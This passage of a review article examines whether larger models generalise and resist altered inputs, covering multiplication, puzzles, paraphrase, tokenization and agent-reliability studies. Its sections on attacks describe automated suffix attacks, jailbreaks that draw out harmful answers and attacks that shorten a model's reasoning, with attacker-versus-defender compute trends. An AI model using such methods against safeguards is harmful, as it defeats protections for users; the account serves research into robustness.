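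The evidence suggests that coverage is the most likely cause of a plateau on unfamiliar data and that model size is the least likely, except where training data are scarce. This explanation is weakened by the lack of an agreed measure of coverage. Researchers can show after training that one source of images gives a better line than another, but the 300 million Google images that failed to raise one network above the line would have looked like an excellent source beforehand. Similarity to the test set explains part of the difference between sources, but Mayilvahanan's group did not determine how much diversity and density contribute.

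Web-scale training also makes the question harder to study. The drawings in ImageNet-Sketch were unfamiliar to classifiers trained only on photographs, but they are much less unfamiliar to a model trained on a large part of the public web. A high score from such a model therefore doesn't show that it is accurate on unfamiliar data. A convincing test now needs material that its makers can show was absent from training.

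## Do larger models learn rules that carry over to new problems?

There are about 8 billion ways to multiply one five-digit number by another, and no training set contains them all. A pupil who knows long multiplication can solve any of them, including ones they have never seen, by breaking the problem into single-digit products, carrying and adding. This is compositional generalisation, the ability to combine known parts in new ways. If the pupil has practised only on two-digit numbers but can multiply five-digit ones by repeating the same steps more times, that is length generalisation. Multiplication problems are useful for testing both abilities in neural networks, because a researcher who generates the problems knows exactly which ones are not in the training set.

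Early results were poor. In SCAN, a test that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in 2018, a network translates commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. The best-known version trains the network without commands that combine "jump" with other words, then tests it on them. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of the field, describes this as the main test of composition that standard networks failed. Enlarging the network did not reliably help on related tasks. According to *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023), Qiu and colleagues found in 2022 that larger fine-tuned language models were generally no better, or were worse, at turning new kinds of sentence into formal queries. Models that learned from examples in the prompt did improve with size, but smaller fine-tuned models still beat them.

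### Multiplication by matching

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, examined how language models multiply. They represented long multiplication as a graph. Each node is an intermediate result, and arrows lead to it from the earlier results it depends on. For 34 × 27, the nodes include 4 × 7 = 28, the carried 2 and the partial product 238. A problem's depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps in its graph. Researchers can also use the graph to check a model's working step by step.

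ChatGPT multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 55 per cent of the time and GPT-4 59 per cent, but accuracy fell to nearly zero as the numbers grew longer. To test whether the models had simply seen too little multiplication, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million problems of limited size. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones. The same pattern appeared when they trained it on written-out working, and in a much longer training run that went through the data 60 times and cost $50,000.

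A model can get some digits of a product right without following the multiplication procedure. The last digit of 34 × 27 has to be 8, because 4 × 7 ends in 8, and the leading digits of the two numbers give a good idea of how the answer begins. Dziri and colleagues calculated which such shortcuts the data allowed, and found that the models had learned them. The partial calculations behind correct answers had appeared in the training data more often than those behind wrong answers. When the models wrote out their working for four-digit by two-digit products, a size absent from training, 82.3 per cent of the correct final answers came with at least one wrong step.

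This is good evidence that GPT-3 had not learned long multiplication as a general procedure. It is weaker evidence about what larger models can learn, because the group had the budget to fine-tune only one large model and did not vary its size.

### School arithmetic with new numbers

GSM8K is a collection of more than 8,000 school arithmetic word problems. By 2024 the best models solved about 95 per cent of them, but copies of the questions might have been in their training data. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the problems into templates, with blanks for names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. They also wrote harder versions with one or two extra conditions, and versions with an irrelevant remark. In one of these, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller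 than average". The answer is 190. Two of the models, OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

The group tested 25 models, including three sizes of Google's Gemma 2. The table gives the percentage of problems that five of the models solved.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
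| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 46.0 | 40.1 | 4.5 | 15.7 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns rather than reasoning formally. The drop between the first two columns only weakly supports this. With only 100 original problems, a score of 92 per cent has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so the largest Gemma model's drop of 3.7 points could be due to chance. The group acknowledge that under a different statistical test, which other researchers consider more suitable, their results on this point are not significant.

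The other two columns show larger effects, but only the effect of extra conditions shrank consistently as the Gemma models grew. When the problems gained two conditions, the smallest model kept about a ninth of its accuracy and the largest kept more than two thirds. When an irrelevant remark was added, the three models kept 39, 28 and 34 per cent of their accuracy, from smallest to largest. Showing a model eight worked versions of the same problem without the remark usually made little difference. Some of these errors may come from the conventions of school problems, which rarely mention a quantity that the pupil should ignore. But o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, kept 83 per cent of its accuracy with the remark, so even in 2024 the difficulty was not common to all language models.

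In a smaller, direct test of length generalisation, the group fine-tuned Microsoft's Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one extra condition. The model improved slightly on new problems of that kind but got worse on problems with two extra conditions. The group took this as a sign that more training data would not improve reasoning, but one small model and one narrow dataset are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion.

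### Apple's puzzles and the replies

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a study of reasoning models, which are post-trained to write out long chains of thought before they answer. The researchers used four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023.

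Each model's accuracy fell as the puzzles grew, and reached zero beyond some size. Reasoning models solved larger puzzles than ordinary versions of the same models. Near the size at which they failed, they wrote shorter chains of thought, although they were well within their output limit. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt hardly helped. The number of moves a puzzle required did not explain where they failed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 31-move Hanoi puzzle almost every time, but could not solve an 11-move version of River Crossing. In that puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there.

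Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, making two main criticisms. Some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people, yet the original study counted these as failures. Lawsen also argued that the Hanoi answers were too long for the models to write out. At about ten tokens per move, 13 disks need some 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 allowed. One model had stopped partway, writing "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, nearly all the answers were correct, though there were few trials.

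The Apple group accepted part of this, and their revised version dropped Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. But they rejected the claim that length explained the failures. An 8-disk solution takes only about 2,500 tokens, and the models typically made their first illegal move around move 40 of 255. They also pointed out that programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common in textbooks and online, so a model can reproduce one from memory.

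An independent replication supports one side of the debate on the Tower of Hanoi and the other on River Crossing. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the Tower of Hanoi only a few moves at a time, each time from the current position. It still began to fail at around 8 disks, so the length of the answer cannot have been the whole problem. After they removed the impossible cases from River Crossing, the model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, and struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

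The 100-pair puzzle is easier than it sounds because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time. This takes 197 crossings and never separates an actor from their agent. A model that finds this routine only has to repeat it. Gemini's success is a real case of length generalisation, but the rule is very simple. The smaller puzzles with a boat for three have few valid solutions and no such routine, so the solver has to search.

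Learning a rule can mean being able to state it or being able to carry it out. In the Hanoi study, the models could write programs that stated the procedure, but they could not work through 255 moves themselves, move by move. The study did not compare models of different sizes from the same family, so it does not show whether larger models would have succeeded.

### What the training set has to cover

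A third 2025 study, *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues), did vary model size and found that it made almost no difference. The researchers trained language models from scratch on an artificial task, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. The task uses two operations on short strings of letters. Rotation replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. Shifting moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. Each problem requires two operations in a row, and the model writes the intermediate string before the final one.

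The models were right every time on combinations they had seen in training. The group then trained models on three of the four possible combinations (rotate twice, rotate then shift, shift then rotate) and tested them on the fourth, shifting twice. Only 0.01 per cent of the answers were completely correct. The models nearly always wrote the right intermediate string and then the wrong final one. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters to get back to four.

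Models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters behaved similarly, as did two existing models with 8 and 14 billion parameters after fine-tuning on the task. A tiny amount of new data had a much larger effect than model size. When about 1.5 in every 10,000 fine-tuning examples contained the missing combination, the models quickly learned it.

Zhao and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning reproduces patterns from the training data and breaks down outside them. They support this with a theorem, which in simplified form is

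test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more data

B is the largest possible error on one example. Δ measures how far the test problems differ from the training problems, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The theorem guarantees good results when Δ is small, but it does not imply bad results when Δ is large. If the test contains only combinations absent from training, Δ is 1 and the right-hand side is at least 2B, twice the largest possible error, so the formula allows any result, including a perfect score.

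The experiment itself is more informative, but the models saw only three combinations in training, and in these a shift in the first step was always followed by a rotation. A model that learned "after a shift, rotate" would have made no mistakes in training, so nothing in the data favoured the more general rule. This leaves open what happens when the training set rules out such shortcuts.

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, tested this with many more parts. They built families of tasks from a stock of modules, each a small table of numbers that defines part of a calculation. A task adds several modules together and applies the result to an input. Choosing six of 32 modules gives 906,192 possible selections, and allowing different weights for the modules gives more. They trained plain neural networks, with no special machinery for combining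 parts, on some tasks and tested them on the rest.

Generalisation improved with more training tasks and, given enough of those, with larger networks. With 16 modules and up to three per task, the networks' outputs on unseen combinations matched the correct ones with an R² between 0.95 and 1. This held whether the instructions named the modules in words, encoded them as scrambled numbers or only gave examples of the task. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks, so the share of combinations the networks had to see fell as the number of possible tasks rose.

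The group also proved that a larger network need not simply memorise more. Storing each combination separately takes a network that grows exponentially with the number of modules in a task. A network that represents the modules and adds them up needs neurons only in proportion to the number of modules, so this general solution is much smaller when there are many combinations. The proof shows that such a network exists, but not that training will find it.

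Generalisation depended on coverage here too. It failed when a module was missing from training and got worse when some modules were rare. It also failed when one group of modules never appeared with the others. If training includes "red" only with fruit and "large" only with animals, for example, the data don't determine what a large red thing should look like. Scale helped in this experiment because the data connected the parts, whereas Zhao and colleagues' three combinations connected them too weakly.

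Work on images suggests the same conclusion. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied the amount of data, the number of concepts and the share of combinations that training covered. They found that diversity, rather than volume alone, drove generalisation. CLIP did better than chance on new combinations but was far from perfect. Nobody knows which parts and combinations web text covers, so the conditions for success are much harder to check there than in these experiments.

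### Analogy

An analogy carries a pattern of relations from one subject to another. A student who knows how planets relate to the Sun can work out that the nucleus corresponds to the Sun in a simple model of the atom, although the two have little else in common. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied this in very small transformers. They invented two groups of entities with the same internal relations, like two families with identical family trees. They trained the model on facts about relations within each group and on pairs of corresponding members, leaving some pairs out. To name a missing counterpart, the model had to use the member's place in its group. A separate test of composition required it to chain two known relations, as in working out that a father's mother is a grandmother.

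The models first memorised the training facts, then learned to compose relations, and only later learned the analogy. Composition improved steadily with width, but analogy did not. Models with a width of 64 (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token) almost never learned the analogy, models with widths of 128 and 256 often did, and models with a width of 512 found it harder again. Deeper models also did worse until the researchers adjusted the learning rate. The same adjustment might help the widest models, so this is not firm evidence that size itself makes analogy harder to learn. The test was also tiny. The standard settings held out one of ten pairs, so each run's score depends on a single pair, and the results average three runs.

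The study is more convincing about how the models did it. As the analogy emerged, corresponding members of the two groups moved into matching positions in the model's internal space. The model could then get from any member to its counterpart by adding the same list of numbers:

counterpart ≈ member + f

A single f works for every pair, including pairs missing from training, so this is a rule in a fairly strong sense. The researchers saw a similar alignment inside two versions of Gemma 2 when they put a small analogy in the prompt. This evidence is correlational, and they did not show that the larger models depend on the alignment, but it does count against the idea that transformers can only retrieve stored answers.

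### Puzzles, proofs and an unseen training method

ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, was meant to test the ability to work out new rules, in a way that memorising could not help. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. For years, larger language models made little progress. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in December 2024 that GPT-3 had scored 0 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4o 5 per cent in 2024. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent when it used 172 times as much computation on its answers.

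Scaling alone did not produce the jump from 5 to 75.7 per cent. OpenAI had trained o3 to reason with reinforcement learning and had included ARC's public training puzzles in its data, and o3 used far more computation on each puzzle than GPT-4o did. The further 12 points required 172 times as much test-time compute, a steeply diminishing return. Later editions of the test are harder. ARC-AGI-2 (2025) tests composition with more puzzles in which several rules interact, and ARC-AGI-3 (2026) tests exploration with small games that come without instructions.

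Mathematics now provides stronger evidence than any puzzle set. A model cannot copy the solution to an open problem from its training data, because nobody has written one. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems, Retraction Watch reported that month. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models only recombine stored answers. They are consistent with the weaker claim that the models combine known techniques in new ways, but that is compositional generalisation, and much human mathematics works the same way. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

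A test in AI research the same month gave a very different result. Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, after thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Two newer models that had already been exposed to the method did better, but did not fully solve the task either. This was only one task, and a demanding one, since most human researchers would not have found the method. Still, prior exposure to the method clearly helped, much as a few examples of the missing combination helped Zhao and colleagues' small models.

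Mathematics has an enormous written record of techniques, and a model can often check a step of a proof as it goes, whereas a new training method has to be tested in slow, noisy experiments, and most failures go unpublished. These differences may mean that models generalise well where training has densely covered the parts of a problem and they can test their own attempts, and much less well where either condition is missing. This interpretation fits the controlled experiments, but it was made after the fact. Nobody has yet used a measure of coverage to predict which open problems a model will solve.

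### Which of these gains come from scale?

Only experiments that compare models of different sizes can show whether larger models learn rules that carry over to new problems, and few of these experiments hold everything else fixed. Redhardt and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that scale helps. They enlarged the same plain networks and saw better results on unseen combinations. Minegishi and colleagues found the same for chained relations, though both studies used artificial data. The Gemma 2 scores suggest a similar benefit for real language models on problems with extra conditions, but Google also trained the larger models on more text, so size and data both contributed.

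By contrast, a nearly 50,000-fold increase in parameters did not help the models that had seen three combinations of two operations. The larger Gemma models also lost about as much of their accuracy as the smallest did when a problem included an irrelevant remark. In both cases, training left the model with a shortcut that worked, and adding parameters created no pressure to replace it.

There is not enough public information to divide up the results from reasoning models in this way, including o3's score and the mathematical proofs. These systems build on large pre-trained models, and scale may well have been necessary, since a small model given the same reasoning training might have achieved much less. But they also depend on reinforcement learning and long computation at test time, so their results show what scale can do together with other methods rather than alone.

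## Does scale make models robust to altered and hostile inputs?

A robust model should do equally well when a prompt changes but the task stays essentially the same, such as when a user rewords a question, pastes in an irrelevant email or asks for 410 words instead of 400. These changes happen by accident in ordinary use, whereas an attacker looks for the changes the model handles worst. A model can therefore cope with nearly all accidental changes and still be easy to attack.

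Most of the evidence on how model size affects robustness to accidental input changes comes from Qwen3, a family of Alibaba models whose parameters anyone can download. The models in these studies have between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters. They share a design, so they are better suited to studying size than models from different companies, but they were not all trained the same way. According to the Qwen3 technical report, Alibaba post-trained the models with up to 14 billion parameters by having them imitate larger ones, which may make them look unusually good compared with the 32-billion-parameter model.

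### Irrelevant text

Lee, Jo and colleagues (*Lost in the Noise*, 2026) added irrelevant text to questions from 11 datasets on reasoning, document search, social bias and the use of software tools. The text was a random document, a random chat or a passage that resembled the question but did not help answer it. They discarded passages that changed or revealed the right answer.

For most models, the look-alike passages lowered scores the most. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's strongest models of 2025, fell from an average of 77.8 to 48.0. A small model with 8 billion parameters fell from 32.4 to 6.3, a loss of 81 per cent. These averages are harmonic means, which a single very low score can pull down sharply, and the small model scored only 0.8 on one test of tool use. With ordinary averages, the losses are 29 per cent for Gemini and 45 per cent for the small model.

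The group compared six Qwen3 models to study the effect of size. Larger models generally lost less, but the only big improvement came between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the results for 14 and 32 billion were nearly identical. This is the clearest plateau in the research on harmless alterations. It fits the results for Google's Gemma 2 models on school arithmetic, where an irrelevant remark reduced the largest model's accuracy about as much as the smallest's.

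### The same question in other words or other tokens

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models several paraphrases of each question. They had each model always choose its most probable next token, so any change in the answer came from the wording, not chance. Human annotators agreed that 92 to 98 per cent of a sample of paraphrases had exactly the same meaning.

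Average accuracy usually changed by less than five points, even though the grades on many individual questions changed. The group's mismatch rate is the share of questions for which the grade on the original wording differs from the most common grade across all wordings. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 16.9 per cent both on the original wording and by majority vote, but its mismatch rate was 23.1 per cent.

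A mismatch can also be a switch between answering and declining to answer. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, the same model was right about 1 per cent of the time and had a mismatch rate of 21.8 per cent, so nearly all of those mismatches must have been switches between a wrong answer and no answer. The smallest model had a mismatch rate of 9.1 per cent on this test, but it never gave a right answer, so its consistency does not show robustness. The mathematics tests are easier to interpret.

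Inputs can also be altered by changing how the text is split into tokens, without changing the text itself. A tokenizer normally splits a given text the same way every time, but other splits are possible. For example, "time" could reach a model as one token or as "t" followed by "ime". Such splits can occur in practice when developers modify a tokenizer after training. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) tested random splits in 27 languages.

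The table's two paraphrase columns show the mismatch rate that Faghih and colleagues measured, and the two token columns show the share of accuracy that models lost in Ghosh and Jyothi's tests. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

| Qwen3 model | Paraphrase: school arithmetic | Paraphrase: TruthfulQA | Odd tokens: school arithmetic | Odd tokens: reading questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
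| 0.6 billion | 17.7 | 21.9 | not tested | not tested |
| 1.7 billion | 11.4 | 23.1 | not tested | not tested |
| 4 billion | 5.7 | 19.0 | 21.1 | 14.6 |
| 8 billion | 4.8 | 15.7 | 19.9 | 12.0 |
| 14 billion | 3.3 | 11.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| 32 billion | 4.1 | 13.7 | not tested | not tested |

Faghih's group conclude that larger models are more consistent, and the results in their table largely support this up to 14 billion parameters. However, the 32-billion model has a higher mismatch rate than the 14-billion one on three of their four tests. The differences are small, about ten questions out of 511 on TruthfulQA, so consistency appears to level off rather than decline.

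Robustness to unusual tokens improves steadily with model size across the sizes tested. Ghosh and Jyothi describe the step from 4 to 8 billion parameters as the most important. That is true for the reading questions, but on school arithmetic the step from 8 to 14 billion helped more. On two multiple-choice tests, the 4-billion model's scores were unusable because it often ignored the required answer format. Between 8 and 14 billion parameters, the loss from unusual tokens shrank modestly on both tests, from 9.0 to 7.5 per cent on one and from 8.5 to 7.2 per cent on the other.

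Robustness depended on language as well as model size. When text was split almost into single letters, the Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters kept close to its normal accuracy in English, but its accuracy fell much further in Basque and Hungarian. English dominates the training data of most models, so this difference may be another effect of coverage.

### Near-identical instructions

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, found that models that followed an instruction often failed when it changed slightly, as when a summary's word limit rises from 600 to 610. They tested 46 models on 541 groups of ten similar instructions. The instructions in one group include a request for a blog post of at least 400 words, the same request reworded, and a request for a post of around 450 words. A model gets credit for a group only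 if it follows all ten instructions.

GPT-5 followed 95.9 per cent of the original instructions but completed only 78.4 per cent of the groups. For the smallest Qwen3 model, the figures were 58.0 and 22.2 per cent. Larger Qwen3 models did much better. The 4-billion-parameter model completed 52.5 per cent of the groups and the 8-billion model completed 58.8 per cent. But the 14-billion model beat the 32-billion one, which was at least 15 points behind GPT-5. OpenAI has not published GPT-5's size, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that lead comes from scale.

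The measure is strict because one error fails a whole group. If errors were independent and the ten versions equally hard, a model that follows 95.9 per cent of instructions would pass only 66 per cent of groups (0.959^10). GPT-5 did better than that, so its errors tend to fall in the same groups. By the same arithmetic, much of the difference between small and large models on this test comes from ordinary accuracy rather than a separate gain in stability.

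Qwen3 models handle irrelevant text, paraphrase and near-identical instructions better as they get larger, but the gains level off at around 14 billion parameters. Alibaba trained the largest model differently, which could explain part of this plateau. Controlled comparisons of size mostly stop at 32 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that the plateau holds for models several times larger or for other model families.

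### Training against harmless alterations

Developers can also train models directly for robustness, with mixed results so far. Lee and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward models for both picking out the useful passage and reaching the right answer. When prompts included look-alike passages, this training raised the average score of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters from 24.6 to 33.4, and that of one with 30 billion from 41.6 to 44.4. Rewarding only the right answer raised the scores to 31.5 and 42.3. Fine-tuning on worked examples lowered the original scores to 16.7 and 27.5, which Lee and colleagues attribute to forgetting, in which new training overwrites abilities a model already had.

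Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on English science questions, splitting each question into tokens in 30 different ways. On the multilingual version of the test, accuracy with random splits rose from 71.8 to 74.8 per cent, but accuracy with normal tokens rose by a similar amount, from 78.3 to 81.8 per cent. The relative loss from random splitting stayed at about 8.6 per cent. The model improved at the task without becoming less sensitive to the alteration, like the image classifiers that gain accuracy on shifted photographs without closing the gap with their accuracy on the original ones.

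Training improved instruction-following when it closely matched the test. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned an older Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on groups of similar instructions, and the share of test groups it completed rose from about 35 to more than 45 per cent. Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data slightly lowered the score. The researchers made the training prompts by varying the same original instructions used in the test, so the gain may not extend to unrelated instructions.

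### Attacks on image classifiers

Research on hostile inputs began with images. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a photograph by changing every pixel too slightly for people to notice. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model, add the attacked images to the training set with the correct labels, and repeat.

Larger networks and more data improve adversarial training, but slowly. By 2023 the best classifiers labelled nearly all ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only about 71 per cent of images altered to fool them. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) fitted scaling laws to adversarial training and found that extra compute improved it less than it improves ordinary training.

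*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) derived scaling laws and used them to divide compute better between model size and data. The best resulting model classified 74 per cent of attacked images correctly, and the laws predicted a ceiling of about 90 per cent. From a small test, the researchers estimated that people would also level off near 90 per cent, because some attacks had changed an image so much that its original label no longer fitted. Part of the ceiling therefore comes from the benchmark itself. The gap between 74 and 90 per cent, however, was a weakness of the models, and even nearly closing it by scaling would take an impractical amount of compute.

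### Attacks on language models

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) is the most comprehensive study of how language models' size affects their vulnerability to attacks. The group fine-tuned models from two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, as classifiers for six tasks, such as detecting spam, judging film reviews and checking whether two passwords match. The Pythia models, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens, had 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 models had 0.5 to 14 billion. Even very small models do most of these tasks well, so the group could compare sizes over three orders of magnitude.

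Automated attacks of different strengths then added a short string of text to each input. The attack success rate is the share of a model's correctly classified inputs that it got wrong after the attack. Excluding inputs that the model already got wrong separates lack of robustness from lack of ability.

Without defensive training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, the strongest attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20 per cent of the time against the largest. On spam, though, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the task was to say which of two words is longer. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on two of four tasks. Howe's group suspect that the differences between Qwen2.5 models are small partly because larger models generated much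 of their training text.

Robustness improved more consistently with size in Qwen2.5's chat models. Each larger model was better than the last at resisting attacks designed to obtain harmful answers it would otherwise refuse. Unlike the classifiers, these models had already had safety training, so size may have helped mainly by making that training more effective.

The group used adversarial training to test this idea on the classifiers. In each round they attacked 200 examples, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, attack success fell from over 90 per cent to under 20 per cent within five rounds. Further rounds brought it below 5 per cent for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and therefore fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness. They still needed more compute in total because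 each round used more.

Larger models also transferred the defence better to slightly different attacks. After training against attacks that added text at the end of the input, they kept most of their robustness when the attacker put the text a little earlier. Smaller models improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model of any size reliably resisted text added at the very beginning.

### When attackers and defenders both spend more

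Attack success rose smoothly with the attacker's compute, against both trained and untrained models. Whether scaling favours attackers or defenders therefore depends on how fast each side's costs grow. Howe and colleagues measured both costs as a fraction of the compute used to pre-train the model. For each model size, they then worked out how much an attacker must spend to succeed 2 per cent of the time against a given amount of adversarial training. On logarithmic axes, the relationship is close to a straight line:

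log(attack compute) ≈ s × log(defence compute) + c

The slope s was below 1 for every model size, so the attacker succeeds more often when both sides double their compute. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who used a hundred times more compute would force the attacker to use only ten times more. The slope was even lower when the attack differed from the one used in training.

For any given fraction of pre-training compute used on defence, an attacker had to use a larger fraction to succeed against a larger model. If this trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it. This is a long extrapolation, because the models tested had at most 6.7 billion parameters and only classified text, which gives them far fewer ways to fail than a chatbot.

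The comparison also leaves out that a defender trains a model once, while the attacker in this study must repeat the work for every input. That difference helps the defender if attackers must start afresh each time, but much less if one successful attack works on many inputs. Larger models can also be open to new kinds of attack. Howe's group cite earlier work in which attacks that exploit a model's ability to learn from its prompt were often more successful against larger models.

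### Does longer reasoning protect a model?

A developer can also use more compute when the model answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) attacked two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, while varying how long the models reasoned. On many tasks, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, although they had not been adversarially trained for those tasks.

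Longer reasoning seems to help most when the model has a clear rule to check the request against. When it was debatable whether the rules forbade an answer, longer reasoning did not reliably stop attackers from finding a wording that got one. Other attacks made a model cut its reasoning short or waste it.

Results also vary when the alterations are harmless. Faghih and colleagues found that reasoning made the Qwen3 models more consistent across paraphrases. Dong and colleagues report that more reasoning usually helped with near-identical instructions but hurt the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Lee and colleagues generated five answers to each question and sorted them by length. When the prompt contained look-alike passages, the longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark. Because the comparison was between answers to the same question, the difficulty of the question can't explain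 this result. The comparison doesn't show that length causes the errors, though, since a model that has already gone wrong may write more.

### How much of the robustness comes from size?

Models of similar size differ by as much as models of different sizes within one family. Ghosh and Jyothi report that, when given unusual tokens, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters lost 23.8 per cent of its accuracy, while the Qwen3 model of the same size lost 11.4 per cent. That difference is larger than any improvement they saw between 4 and 14 billion parameters. In Dong and colleagues' test, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 completed 57.1 per cent of the groups of instructions, while Llama 3.3, which is the same size but was trained differently, completed 71.0 per cent.

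Resistance to attack depends even less on size alone. In January 2026 Lee and colleagues gave several models from 2025 harmful requests disguised with known techniques. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has about 120 billion parameters, refused 82.3 per cent of them. DeepSeek-R1, which has more than five times as many parameters, refused 38.7 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 38.1 per cent. The companies' safety training probably explains most of this difference, though the test did not isolate its effect.

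Size alone gives models some resistance to harmless alterations, at least up to about 14 billion parameters. Most of the reliable gains against deliberate attacks come from defensive training. Larger models need fewer examples for this training, and its benefits carry over somewhat better to new attacks. Without this training, size can add little protection, as Howe's spam filters show.

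## Do larger models make their errors less often and more predictably?

An agent is a language model that acts through software tools, for example to search the web or change a booking. Suppose two agents each complete an average of 60 tasks in a test of 100. One completes the same 60 every time, while the other has a 60 per cent chance of completing any given task on each attempt. The first is more reliable because its failures are predictable, like those of the postcode program that fails only on smudged ink.

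To measure this difference, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, run each task several times and calculate

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded on that task. An agent that succeeds on a task half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. The first agent above therefore scores 1, and the second scores 0.04.

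Reliability engineers in other fields also ask for more than an average. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that anyone claiming a system is reliable must define failure, state the operating conditions and provide evidence gathered under those conditions. By their definition, a system behaves reliably if it detects that its reasoning is unsupported and hands the task to a person, although most accuracy scores would count this as a failure.

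### Wrong answers in place of refusals

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Lexin Zhou, Wout Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compared models from three families (GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM) on five kinds of task, including addition and anagrams. The larger and more heavily post-trained models gave more correct answers. But they still made mistakes on items that people find easy, so users could not safely stop checking answers at any level of difficulty. Later models also more often gave a plausible wrong answer, where earlier ones had often avoided the question.

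The models differ in post-training as well as size, so it is hard to attribute the loss of refusals to size. Post-training strongly affects how readily a model declines to answer, and a developer can use it to make a model of any size more or less likely to guess. Some early models also gave off-topic replies instead of answers, which is little evidence of caution.

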